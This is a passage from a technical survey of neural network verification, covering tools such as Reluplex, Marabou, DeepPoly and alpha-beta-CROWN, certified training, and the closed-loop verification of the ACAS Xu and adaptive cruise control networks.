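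| 8. Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Refuted | 11.1 |
| 9. Intruder nearby, previous advice "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 27.7 |
| 10. Intruder far away, previous advice "strong left": "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 |

The whole set took about ten days of computing. Pulina and Tacchella's network had three hidden neurons, so proofs about networks with 300 were a large advance.

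The refutations are at least as informative as the proofs. Property 2 failed on 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues then decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable, which meant the mistake was in the property. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, so they may keep advising a turn even when the intruder is far away. Property 8 exposed a real fault, an input on which the network differed from the table. Reluplex confirmed a discrepancy that the engineers had already seen in simulations, and they planned to retrain the network.

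Some of the proofs also cover less than their short descriptions suggest. Property 3 concerns an intruder between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, with both aircraft flying at more than 950 feet per second. At those speeds, aircraft flying head-on would meet in under a second, too soon for a turn to help much. Each of the ten properties concerns only a single piece of advice, and Katz and colleagues left it to future work to prove that an aircraft following the networks' advice would avoid a collision.

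Reluplex also tested local robustness around five inputs to one network. For one of these, it found an input within 0.05 that changed the network's advice, and proved there was none within 0.025. Proving robustness for all inputs at once was possible only on small networks, because it means comparing two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs.

The Stanford group later replaced Reluplex with a tool called Marabou, but researchers still work on the original algorithm. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) builds on it to verify convolutional networks, which engineers often use for images.

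### Two other verifiers

Huang and colleagues wanted to check image classifiers, which are far larger than the ACAS Xu networks. Their tool, DLV, replaces the infinitely many points around an image with a finite set. The user or the tool chooses small steps, such as raising or lowering certain pixel values by a fixed amount, and DLV searches for a combination of steps that changes the classification. It does the same to the values inside the network, layer by layer.

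One example shows why DLV also searches the deeper layers. A small network was trained to tell whether a point lies above or below a curve, and DLV checked a square around one input. The network gave the same answer for the centre of the square and the eight points one step away, so the first check passed, even though the network gave a different answer for some other points in the square. DLV found one of those points when it searched the next layer.

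DLV could run on a network with 138 million parameters, and it took about 20 minutes to alter an image of a stop sign so that a classifier read it as a speed limit. Its safety guarantee is weaker than Reluplex's because it holds only if the steps are so small that no misclassified point lies between two neighbouring points. Huang and colleagues admitted that computing such steps isn't practical. Katz and colleagues made the same objection, noting that Reluplex leaves no gaps between points. Huang and colleagues replied that digital images consist of discrete values, and that Reluplex might never scale from 300 ReLUs to the 630,016 in their network for handwritten digits.

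Each side correctly identified the other's weakness. But the argument from discrete pixels only works if the steps are as small as the smallest possible pixel change, and in the digit experiment DLV changed values in a hidden layer by a whole unit at a time. So on large networks, DLV gave stronger evidence when it found a misclassification than when it found none.

Ehlers's tool, Planet, considers the whole continuous region, as Reluplex does, but it starts with an approximation. If a ReLU's input b lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output f must satisfy

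$$f \ge 0, \qquad f \ge b, \qquad f \le \frac{u\,(b-l)}{u-l}.$$

On a graph, these three lines form a triangle that contains the ReLU's bent line. In the absolute-value network, both ReLUs have l = −1 and u = 1, so the last inequality gives f₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and f₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these gives y ≤ 1, which proves, without splitting anything, that y never exceeds 1.5.

In larger networks, the triangles are usually too loose for this to be enough. Planet then uses a SAT solver, a program for true-or-false puzzles, to choose which ReLUs to fix as on or off. When a combination is impossible, the solver records why and avoids trying it again. Unlike Reluplex, Planet also supports max-pooling, an operation common in image networks that passes on the largest of several values.

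Ehlers tested Planet on 500 problems about a network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. General-purpose solvers were too slow to be practical until Ehlers gave them the triangle constraints. With those constraints, Gurobi was slightly faster than Planet in most cases, which suggests that the triangle approximation mattered more than the rest of Planet.

A second test used a network that reads handwritten digits. For one image of a 3, Planet proved in under two minutes that changes of up to 8% to the pixels away from the border could never make the network read it as a 4. When Ehlers allowed changes of 12%, the program ran for four hours without an answer.

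### Why some networks defeat every verifier

Timeouts like this one come partly from the difficulty of the problem, not just from poor programming. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if anyone can check a proposed solution quickly. Verification is in NP because checking a claimed violation only requires running the network on that input. An NP-complete problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP.

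To prove this, Katz and colleagues turned another NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "p or not q or r", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate this clause:

$$c = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - p - (1 - q) - r\big).$$

If at least one part of the clause is true, the ReLU receives zero or less, so c = 1. If all three parts are false, the ReLU outputs 1 and c = 0. The network has one such unit per clause and adds up the c values. A verifier must decide whether any input makes the total equal the number of clauses. Such an input solves the puzzle, and if none exists, the puzzle has no solution.

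The one loophole is that a network's inputs can be fractions such as 0.5. Two extra ReLUs for each variable can close it by computing ReLU(ε − p) + ReLU(p − 1 + ε) for some very small ε. This sum is at least ε/2 only when p is within ε/2 of 0 or 1, so requiring a sum of at least ε/2 keeps the inputs close to true or false. The required total must also allow for these small deviations.

A verifier that could check every ReLU network quickly could therefore also solve 3-SAT and every other problem in NP quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. But the result concerns the worst case. The networks that engineers train are not 3-SAT problems in disguise, and in the ACAS Xu experiments the nested splits never came close to 300 deep.

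In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time, as Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported on their blog, *Computational Complexity*. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave another refutation. Arguments that verification is hard therefore lose their support if they assumed the hypothesis. Verification is still NP-complete, and it is still unknown whether P equals NP, meaning whether fast algorithms exist for all such problems.

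### An agenda from 2016

Verification researchers thought they needed more than a faster solver. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016), first written for a workshop on AI safety and control at Carnegie Mellon University, set out a wider agenda. A verifier normally needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to check. Seshia and colleagues argued that learning makes all three hard to supply, and named five challenges.

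Researchers began with the problem of modelling the environment. A car in rush-hour traffic meets so many kinds of behaviour that engineers may not even be able to list the relevant variables. The usual cautious approach of allowing for anything that might happen would produce too many false alarms to be useful. Human drivers add to the difficulty because models of them depend on limited data.

The second challenge Seshia and colleagues listed was specification, with the example of a module that distinguishes people from other objects. The third was modelling the learning system itself, which has a huge number of parameters and may keep changing as new data arrives. The fourth was computation. Better SAT and SMT solvers had driven progress in checking hardware and software, and they wanted comparable tools for learning systems. These tools would also generate realistic test data and handle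 questions about probabilities as well as yes-or-no ones. The last challenge was to design systems that are correct by construction, so that engineers don't have to look for faults afterwards.

The three verifiers mainly addressed the computational challenge. They kept modelling manageable by working on networks that had already been trained, and they handled specification by checking only properties that people could already write down.

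Seshia and colleagues recommended getting around the specification problem by stating requirements for the whole system instead of the network. Engineers may never be able to define what a pedestrian detector should do, but they can easily require that a car keep a minimum distance from every object while it is moving. To prove that the car meets this requirement, a verifier needs models of how the car moves and what the objects around it might do, as well as the network. Reluplex, DLV and Planet analyzed only the network.

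## Which older methods did the verification tools come from?

Other groups soon joined those in Oxford, Stanford and Bremen, and by 2019 researchers had built neural network verifiers from four older methods: SMT solving, abstract interpretation, mathematical optimisation, and reachability analysis from hybrid systems research. In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Liu, Arnon and colleagues sorted the tools by technique into reachability, optimisation and search, and had to put many of them in two categories. The categories overlap because almost all the tools compute bounds, which are guaranteed limits on each neuron's output.

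### Bounding a small network

The absolute-value network from earlier, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), has the property that y never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. The method that takes the least computation is to pass intervals through the network. Each ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1, so this method only shows that y lies between 0 and 2, which isn't enough to prove the property. The bound is loose because the method ignores that both ReLUs depend on the same x and so can't both reach 1 at once.

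Linear bounds prove the property, because the top edges of Planet's triangles for these ReLUs, (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, always add up to 1 when the x cancels. Planet gives its triangles to a solver for linear constraints, but many later tools do this step without one. They keep one line above each ReLU and one below it, and substitute these lines backwards through the network until only the inputs remain. This is the most precise common form of bound propagation, and it takes only multiplication and addition.

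The choice of line below the ReLU also matters. Any line αx with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound. Suppose x can range from −1 to 2 and we want to prove that y is never negative. If α is 1 for the first ReLU and 0 for the second, we get y ≥ x, which only proves that y is at least −1. If both ReLUs have the same α, the x terms cancel again and we get y ≥ 0.

A verifier can also split the problem into cases, as Reluplex does. With x between −1 and 1 again, splitting the range at zero leaves only one ReLU on in each half, and even plain intervals then prove that y never exceeds 1. Verifier designers have to balance splitting against tightening the bounds, because tighter bounds take longer to compute but leave fewer cases to check.

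### SMT solving: Reluplex, Marabou and NeuralSAT

Reluplex's successor, Marabou, comes mainly from Stanford and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. It began as a rewrite of Reluplex, but Wu, Isac and colleagues report in *Marabou 2.0* (2024) that it no longer uses Reluplex's repair procedure by default. The new procedure adds up how far each ReLU is from being correct and tries to reduce the total to zero. Marabou also runs bound propagation at every stage of its search, and it can pass a whole problem to Gurobi.

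SMT researchers expect a solver to justify its answers, and Marabou can write out a proof for a separate program to check. For the small network, the proof could be an instruction to add the two upper bounds. Adding them shows that y is at most 1, which contradicts a supposed violation with y above 1.5. The checker only has to do the addition, so nobody has to trust the search that found the proof. Proofs about larger networks need an instruction like this for every case the solver considered. When Wu and colleagues wrote, proof production didn't yet work with some of Marabou's features, such as parallel solving.

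NeuralSAT came from George Mason University and the University of Virginia. In *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023) argued that Reluplex and Planet didn't scale because their designers had given up clause learning, in which a solver records why a combination of choices fails. The criticism fits Reluplex better than Planet, whose SAT solver did learn clauses.

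Their worked example has two inputs, a between −1 and 1 and b between −2 and 2, and two ReLUs:

$$p = \mathrm{ReLU}(-0.5a + 0.5b + 1), \qquad q = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1).$$

The output is q − p − 1, and the claim is that it is never positive. NeuralSAT proceeds as follows:

1. Bounds for the whole network allow an output of up to 1, so the question is still open.
2. Suppose q is off. The output is then −p − 1, which is at most −1. NeuralSAT records that q must be on in any violation.
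3. With q on, a + b is more than 1. The input to p is then at least 0.5, so p must be on too.
4. With both on, the output is 1.5a + 0.5b − 3, which is at most −0.5. No violation exists.

In a large network, one recorded fact can rule out an enormous number of combinations. Duong and colleagues found that recording such facts (clause learning) and occasionally restarting the search let NeuralSAT verify 53% more problems on a hard benchmark.

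### Abstract interpretation: AI2, DeepPoly and PyRAT

In 2018 a group at ETH Zurich published AI2, which Urban and Miné call the first use of abstract interpretation to verify neural networks. Pulina and Tacchella had already enclosed single neurons in boxes, but they used a solver for the rest. AI2 instead passes a shape through the whole network, layer by layer. The group tried intervals, general polyhedra and zonotopes, and found that zonotopes balanced speed and precision well. On networks that recognize handwritten digits and have up to 18,000 hidden neurons, AI2 checked local robustness in less than ten seconds on average.

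A zonotope describes every value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, each of which lies between −1 and 1. In the small network, x is simply one such unknown, e. DeepZ, the group's next method, encloses a ReLU in a band with parallel edges, which adds a new unknown for the approximation error:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = 0.25 + 0.5e + 0.25e_1, \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = 0.25 - 0.5e + 0.25e_2.$$

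The e terms partly cancel in the sum, leaving y = 0.5 + 0.25e₁ + 0.25e₂. The exact range of y is therefore 0 to 1.

DeepPoly followed in 2019. It stores an upper and a lower line for each neuron and substitutes them backwards, as in the first example. According to Urban and Miné, it was generally faster than DeepZ and often more precise, and the group ran it on networks with up to 88,500 hidden neurons. DeepZ and DeepPoly both allow for rounding errors, which Reluplex did not fully do. The group collected its methods in a toolbox called ERAN. A later version of DeepPoly for graphics processors ran up to 170 times faster and handled networks with up to 967,000 neurons.

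PyRAT comes from CEA-List, a French public research institute that also develops Frama-C, a platform the avionics industry uses to analyse C code. PyRAT's developers say in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) that it relies mainly on several kinds of zonotope and allows for rounding errors when it runs on an ordinary processor.

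### Optimisation and machine learning: from integer programs to CROWN

A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. In 2017 several groups described ReLU networks this way. For a ReLU with an input b between a negative number l and a positive number u, an output f, and a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, one version of the encoding is

$$0 \le f \le u\,\delta, \qquad b \le f \le b - l\,(1-\delta).$$

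These constraints force f to equal b when δ is 1, so the ReLU is on, and force f to be 0 when δ is 0. If δ can also be a fraction between 0 and 1, they describe exactly Planet's triangle. A mixed-integer solver usually starts by allowing fractions and then fixes the integer variables one at a time, so it does much the same work as Planet.

Vincent Tjeng, Kai Xiao and Russ Tedrake of MIT built a tool called MIPVerify on this encoding. Urban and Miné report that it found the nearest adversarial example 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. Its running time depended mostly on how many ReLUs the initial bounds left undecided, and much less on the total number in the network, which is a strong reason to put effort into the bounds.

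Eric Wong and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University wanted to train robust networks as well as check them. They used duality, a standard technique that replaces the search for the worst case with a search for multipliers that prove a limit on it. In the small network, we used the multipliers 1 and 1 when we added the two upper bounds. Multipliers don't have to be optimal to give a valid limit, so a quick calculation that finds good ones is enough. Wong and Kolter found such a calculation, which needs only a backward pass through the network, like those in ordinary training.

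In 2018, Huan Zhang, Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues published CROWN, which propagates linear bounds through networks with many kinds of activation function, including S-shaped ones. CROWN came from machine learning researchers and DeepPoly from abstract interpretation researchers, but their calculations are so similar that Wu and colleagues list them as a single analysis.

CROWN grew into alpha-beta-CROWN, whose development team is now at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. "Alpha" refers to the slopes of the lower lines, which the program adjusts step by step to tighten the final bound. "Beta" refers to a way of using splits. Kolter and Shiqi Wang both helped write the beta-CROWN paper. Wang had earlier worked on two fast verifiers, ReluVal and Neurify, which combined interval formulas with splitting. Neurify was about 5,000 times faster than Reluplex on the ACAS Xu networks.

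### Reachability analysis: NNV, nnenum and CORA

Taylor Johnson's group at Vanderbilt University borrowed a method from hybrid systems research to compute every output a network can reach. Their tool, NNV, first used polyhedra and then switched to star sets. A star set consists of a centre, some directions, and linear constraints on how far one may go in each direction. Multiplying a star set by a layer's weights takes little computation, because only the centre and the directions change.

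At an undecided ReLU, the exact method cuts the star set in two. For the small network, one star set covers x from 0 to 1, where y = x, and the other covers x from −1 to 0, where y = −x. Together they give the exact set of outputs, and each records which inputs lead to which outputs. NNV can therefore return every input that violates a property. For "y never exceeds 0.99", those are the inputs within 0.01 of either end. Most verifiers stop at a single counterexample. To save time, NNV can also keep one star set and enclose the ReLU in Planet's triangle, but the result then includes some outputs that can't occur. On the ACAS Xu networks, the exact version was on average about 19 times faster than Reluplex, and the approximate version about 118 times faster.

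Stanley Bak, now at Stony Brook University, and colleagues reworked the exact method in the tool nnenum, which checked all the ACAS Xu benchmarks in under ten minutes on a laptop. CORA, from Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich, was a toolbox for continuous and hybrid systems by 2015, and its developers later extended it to neural networks. CORA and PyRAT both use zonotopes, but they came from different research communities.

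### Branch and bound on graphics processors

The ACAS Xu networks are small. For larger networks, most of the leading tools now use branch and bound, a general strategy from optimisation. The verifier computes bounds for the whole problem and, if these don't settle it, splits the problem into two cases and computes bounds for each. It drops the settled cases and keeps splitting the rest. In 2018, Rudy Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex and Planet can both be seen as forms of branch and bound. Their own version chose its splits carefully and matched Reluplex's success rate on the ACAS Xu networks in about a hundredth of the time.

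The cases can be ranges of an input or the on and off states of a ReLU. Splitting inputs works well for ACAS Xu, where each network has only five inputs. A small colour photograph has 3,072 inputs, and halving the range of each one once would produce 2³⁰⁷² cases, so for images most tools split on ReLUs. Each split can still double the number of cases. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes how verifiers recompute the bounds after every split to slow this growth.

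Graphics processors speed up bound propagation because they can do the same arithmetic on many sets of numbers at once. Thousands of cases need the same multiplications with slightly different numbers. The simplex method is harder to speed up this way because each step depends on the one before.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) explains, however, that linear bounds don't automatically account for what splitting on a ReLU implies about the inputs, because they treat each neuron separately. Suppose we want to prove that y is never negative in the small network, and we consider the case where the first ReLU is on. Its output is then x and the second ReLU's output is at least 0, so y ≥ x. If the program takes the smallest x in the original range, it gets a lower bound of −1 on y, even though x must be at least 0 when the first ReLU is on.

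Beta-CROWN corrects this by subtracting a multiple of x. Because x isn't negative in this case, subtracting βx can only lower the right-hand side:

$$y \;\ge\; x - \beta x \qquad \text{for any } \beta \ge 0.$$

With β = 1 this becomes y ≥ 0. The program searches for good values of β and α together, and the calculation still runs well on graphics processors. Some tools also add constraints that cover several ReLUs at once, which tightens the bounds further but takes more computation. Brix and colleagues note that every team at the first competition in 2020 used ordinary processors, but by 2022 the three leading teams all used graphics processors and branch and bound.

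### Training networks that are easier to verify

A network trained only for accuracy is often hard to verify and may not be robust. Certified training includes the bounds in the training objective. For a picture of a cat, the bounds give the minimum lead that the "cat" score is guaranteed to have over every other score under all permitted changes to the pixels. Training adjusts the weights to increase that lead. If it is above zero, the network is provably robust on that picture.

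Adversarial training, a more common method, uses the worst altered picture that an attack program can find. This underestimates the danger, because a better attack might exist, while certified training overestimates it. Many recent methods mix the two. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimises

$$w\,L_{\text{bound}} + (1-w)\,L_{\text{attack}},$$

where the first loss comes from the bound, the second comes from the attack, and w sets the balance.

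Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) point out in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that the best results in certified training surprisingly come from plain intervals, the loosest bounds of all. This is plausibly because training can move the weights towards values for which intervals are fairly tight.

Networks trained this way are less accurate. The next table gives figures from Ladner and colleagues for six networks trained with MTL-IBP. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in 10 categories, and TinyImageNet has 200 categories. A change of 2/255 means that every colour value may move by up to 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. The verifier, alpha-beta-CROWN, was run on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

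| Images and permitted change | Network | Correct on unaltered images | Correct and proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
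| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Ordinary classifiers, usually larger ones, have scored above 95% on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures for years. Classifiers protected against changes of 2/255 score at least 10 percentage points lower, and those protected against 8/255 score nearly 40 points lower. A proof exists for only about two-thirds of the pictures at 2/255 and about a third at 8/255. Few people could see a change of 2/255, and the proofs don't cover other changes, such as rotating the picture.

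The undecided cases make some comparisons impossible. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the wide network looks less robust than the standard one. But if it is robust on all its undecided pictures, its true figure is almost 75%, which is higher than the standard network's could be.

Kaulen and colleagues also found that researchers commonly tune these methods on the same test pictures they report results on. When they tuned on separate pictures, their CIFAR-10 results were always worse, so published figures are too optimistic. The figures in the table may have the same problem, since Kaulen proposed that benchmark and built its networks with the same software. After careful tuning, the original interval method from 2018 was still competitive at 8/255, so eight years of newer methods have brought only marginal gains for larger changes. Gains at 2/255 have been clearer.

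### How far the lines have merged

Duong and colleagues list three elements that the best tools shared by 2022: bounds on sets of values, splitting on neurons, and shortcuts for easy problems. Developers have continued to borrow methods from one another. NeuralSAT, an SMT tool, uses bounds from the CROWN family. PyRAT and CORA both split on ReLUs and run on graphics processors. Alpha-beta-CROWN calls a mixed-integer solver for smaller networks. Vibecheck, a 2026 tool that its developers wrote with an AI coding agent, combines zonotopes, star sets, integer programming and CROWN-style bounds.

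In the 2026 competition, a tool's origin made little difference on easy problems, but the tools still differed considerably on hard ones. The first benchmark contains 186 problems about the ACAS Xu networks, each with a time limit of just under two minutes. The second contains 60 problems about the six image classifiers from the previous table.

| Tool | Older method | ACAS Xu problems solved | Image problems solved |
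|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | Optimisation and machine learning | 186 | 38 |
| PyRAT | Abstract interpretation | 186 | 16 |
| CORA | Reachability | 184 | – |
| NeuralSAT | SMT solving | 183 | 20 |
| nnenum | Reachability | 183 | – |
| NNV | Reachability | 177 | 3 |

A dash means Ladner and colleagues give no score for that tool. The second benchmark favours alpha-beta-CROWN, because Kaulen chose 42 of the 60 problems from ones this tool had already solved in under 1,000 seconds. The tool had not solved the other 18 within that limit.

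A deliberately simple entry called SuperSimple helps show which shared technique contributes most to the tools' results. It runs an attack to look for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and alpha-CROWN bounds, without splitting. Across the main benchmarks it found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, while the leader, alpha-beta-CROWN, found 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. So most of the leader's proofs probably depended on splitting. The gap in proofs somewhat overstates the value of splitting, because SuperSimple had no graphics processor and the proposers of some benchmarks had removed problems that CROWN alone could solve.

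The tools still differ in what a user can conclude from a "proved" answer. Marabou can produce a proof that another program checks, and NeuralSAT's developers have published work on doing the same. Ladner and colleagues want the competition to require such proofs eventually, but it doesn't yet. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, who include developers of Marabou, PyRAT and NNV, warn that the network in a proof can still differ from the deployed one because of rounding. They also describe training and verification as largely separate, so the property a network learns may differ from the one a verifier later checks. Certified training narrows that gap for local robustness, but local robustness is a property of the network alone. NNV and CORA can also analyze how a network and the plant it controls behave together over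 time, which is what control engineers need.

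## How is a neural network verified inside a feedback loop?

Suppose a verifier proves that a car's neural network always brakes when an obstacle is less than 50 metres ahead. The car may still crash, because a car travelling at 30 metres per second and slowing by 5 metres per second every second needs 90 metres to stop. Whether it stops in time depends on its speed, its brakes and what the network does at every later moment, so a proof of safety has to cover the closed loop formed by the network and the car. *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran and Xiang, 2020) points out that the requirements then usually concern the states of the plant (here, the car), not the outputs of the network.

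Reluplex proved several properties of the advice given by the ACAS Xu networks, but not that an aircraft following the advice avoids a collision. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that it does. They made generous assumptions: perfect sensors, an aircraft that turns instantly and exactly as advised, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed.

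Bak and Tran's method works backwards from collisions. They divided all the collision states into about 1.27 million small sets and computed where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. They kept only the earlier states in which the networks would have given the advice that led to the collision, and repeated the step. If this process traces a collision back to a point where the aircraft are still out of the system's range, the system is unsafe. To avoid analysing the networks' layers, they rounded the positions, headings and speeds of the two aircraft to a grid, computed the networks' inputs from the rounded values, and ran the networks on every relevant grid point.

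The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the original networks, without rounding, also failed in those cases. In one case, a faster intruder was approaching from behind and the aircraft was already moving out of its path, but the networks turned the aircraft back into the intruder's path. Random testing rarely finds such cases. In level flight, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced about 17 collisions on average, and when the aircraft were also getting closer vertically, most batches of that size produced none. Bak and Tran did prove the rounded system safe for an aircraft flying at 1,000 feet per second or faster, and the proof took 32 minutes.

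### Why errors build up

Most closed-loop tools work forwards in time. The network reads the plant's state at regular intervals, and its command stays fixed until the next reading. The verifier follows the same rhythm:

1. Start with a set that contains every possible initial state.
2. Enclose all the commands the network could give for those states.
3. Hold the command for one interval and enclose the plant's motion.
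4. Take the states at the end of the interval as the new starting set, and go back to step 2.

If no enclosure contains an unsafe state, the system is safe up to the last time interval computed. If one does, the system may still be safe, because an enclosure can include states the system never reaches. The tools have to approximate because no algorithm can decide for every nonlinear plant whether it reaches a given state.

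Each enclosure is the starting point for the next, so errors can build up. Take a plant that obeys dx/dt = u and a controller that reads x every half second and applies u = −x. The next state is x + 0.5u, which equals 0.5x, so if x starts in [1, 2], the next state lies in [0.5, 1]. But an interval analysis treats x and u as independent, so it adds [1, 2] to [−1, −0.5] and gets [0, 1.5].

At each step, the true range becomes half as wide, while the computed range becomes one and a half times as wide. After ten steps, the true state is below 0.002, but the computed range runs from about −29 to 29. The controller works, but this range is too wide for the tool to prove anything useful about it.

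The remedy is to record how the command depends on the state, with shared unknowns like those in a zonotope. Write x = 1.5 + 0.5e, with e between −1 and 1. Then u = −1.5 − 0.5e, and

$$x + 0.5u = (1.5 + 0.5e) + (-0.75 - 0.25e) = 0.75 + 0.25e,$$

which lies between 0.5 and 1, the exact answer. A real network isn't a simple formula, so tools approximate it with one and add a margin for the error. If the network's command is within 0.1 of −x, for example, the next state is 0.5x plus or minus 0.05, so it lies between 0.45 and 1.05. Later steps add new errors, but this loop also halves the old ones, so the total never exceeds 0.1.

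A Taylor model is a polynomial with an error margin. Flow*, a tool for hybrid systems that came out in 2013, already used Taylor models to enclose the motion of nonlinear plants, but it had no way to include a neural network.

### Verisig, Sherlock and ReachNN

Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, found a way to turn the network itself into a hybrid system. Their method works for the S-shaped function σ, which Pulina and Tacchella had enclosed in boxes. Suppose a neuron receives the input z. Define g(t) = σ(tz) and let t run from 0 to 1 like a clock. Then

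$$g(0) = 0.5, \qquad \frac{dg}{dt} = z\,g\,(1-g), \qquad g(1) = \sigma(z).$$

The neuron's output is therefore the value g reaches at t = 1. If z = 2, g rises from 0.5 to about 0.88. Each layer becomes one mode of the hybrid system, like the thermostat's "on" and "off", and a switch at t = 1 passes the results to the next layer and resets the clock. Flow* can then analyse the network and the plant together.

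Ivanov and colleagues tried this on Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car must back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. Machine learning researchers count the task as solved if a controller scores 90 on average over 100 trials. Ivanov and colleagues wanted to prove that their network, with two layers of 16 neurons, would score at least 90 from every starting position. They divided the positions into 13 ranges and proved the claim for 12 of them in about three hours. In the remaining range, they found a starting position from which the car scored only 88. A second network, with two layers of 20 neurons, steered a quadrotor drone past obstacles. Proving that the drone stayed within 0.32 metres of its planned path took about seven and a half hours.

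Verisig doesn't support ReLUs, but Sherlock, from the University of Colorado, does. In *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*, Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019) ran the network on sample states and fitted a polynomial to its outputs. Because the polynomial only approximates the network, they used integer programming to compute a guaranteed limit on the difference between the two. They then used Flow* to bound the states the plant could reach.

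Dutta and colleagues tested 11 networks with 50 to 500 neurons, on plants with 2 to 17 state variables. In one example, TORA, a network with 300 neurons steadies a cart on a spring by swinging a weight. When they passed only the range of the network's outputs to Flow*, the enclosure became uselessly large after two control steps. With the polynomial, Flow* continued past 20 steps.

Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019) designed *ReachNN* to also work on networks that mix several kinds of neuron. They approximated the network with Bernstein polynomials, which blend its values at the points of a grid. They used a Lipschitz constant to bound the error between grid points, as Zakrzewski had done for fuel gauges. This method makes few assumptions about the network but needs many samples. On one small ReLU network, ReachNN took 53 minutes and Sherlock took 41 seconds. But ReachNN succeeded on two networks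 with S-shaped neurons for which Verisig's enclosures had grown too large.

Other groups combined methods they already had. NNV passes star sets through the network and uses CORA for the plant. CORA's developers later added support for networks, using polynomial zonotopes, which are zonotopes with curved sides. JuliaReach, another older reachability tool, uses Taylor models for the plant and ordinary zonotopes for the network. CROWN-Reach, from the team behind alpha-beta-CROWN, computes linear bounds on the network, combines them with Flow*'s Taylor models, and splits the set of starting states when the result is too loose.

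### The ARCH competition

Since 2019, developers have compared these tools at the annual workshop on Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems (ARCH), in a category for neural network control systems. The category complements VNN-COMP, a competition for tools that verify networks on their own. Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2019) describe the first edition in *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report*. Developers ran three tools, NNV, Sherlock and Verisig, on five problems, using their own computers. The organisers called it a friendly competition and didn't rank the tools.

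No tool could handle all five problems. Sherlock produced results for every problem except balancing a pole on a cart. NNV produced none for three problems because one controller switched abruptly between two commands, another gave more than one command at a time, and CORA ran out of memory on the third while enclosing the plant's states.

By 2024 the category had 12 problems and five tools. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) mentions speed-ups of up to ten times over the year before. In 2026, the category's eighth year, four tools took part: CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and immrax, a newer tool from Georgia Tech. None of the three original tools competed, although researchers at Vanderbilt, where NNV comes from, still led the report. The organisers still don't rank the tools, but since 2023 they have run all of them on the same server, so the times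 are easier to compare.

### The cruise control problem

In one problem, used in the competition since its first year, a car with adaptive cruise control follows another car that suddenly brakes. The controller is a neural network with five layers of 20 neurons. It reads the following car's speed, the gap between the cars, the difference in their speeds and two fixed settings, and commands an acceleration every 0.1 seconds.

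In metres and seconds, the following car starts at a position between 10 and 11 and a speed between 30 and 30.2. The lead car starts between 90 and 110, at a speed between 32 and 32.2, and brakes with a command of −2. The gap must stay above a safe distance for the next five seconds:

$$x_{\text{lead}} - x_{\text{ego}} \;\ge\; 10 + 1.4\,v_{\text{ego}},$$

where "ego" marks the following car. At the start the gap is between 79 and 100 metres, and the safe distance is about 52. The verifier encloses the network's command for all these starting states, encloses the motion of both cars for 0.1 seconds, and repeats this 50 times.

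All four tools proved the property in 2026. CORA took 3.2 seconds, CROWN-Reach 2.9, JuliaReach 0.5 and immrax 0.1, according to Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. Immrax analysed a slightly different system, in which the network adjusts its command continuously. It used an interval method from Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2024), in *Efficient interaction-aware interval analysis of neural network feedback loops*, that accounts for how the plant and the controller affect each other.

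The proof shows that the network doesn't accelerate hard at the wrong moment, but it doesn't show that the network brakes when it should. In five seconds the lead car slows to about 23 metres per second and covers about 139 metres. A following car that ignored it and kept going at 30.2 metres per second would cover 151, so in the worst case the gap would shrink from 79 metres to about 67, still well above the safe distance. Such a car would break the rule only after more than six seconds.

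### What the tools could prove in 2026

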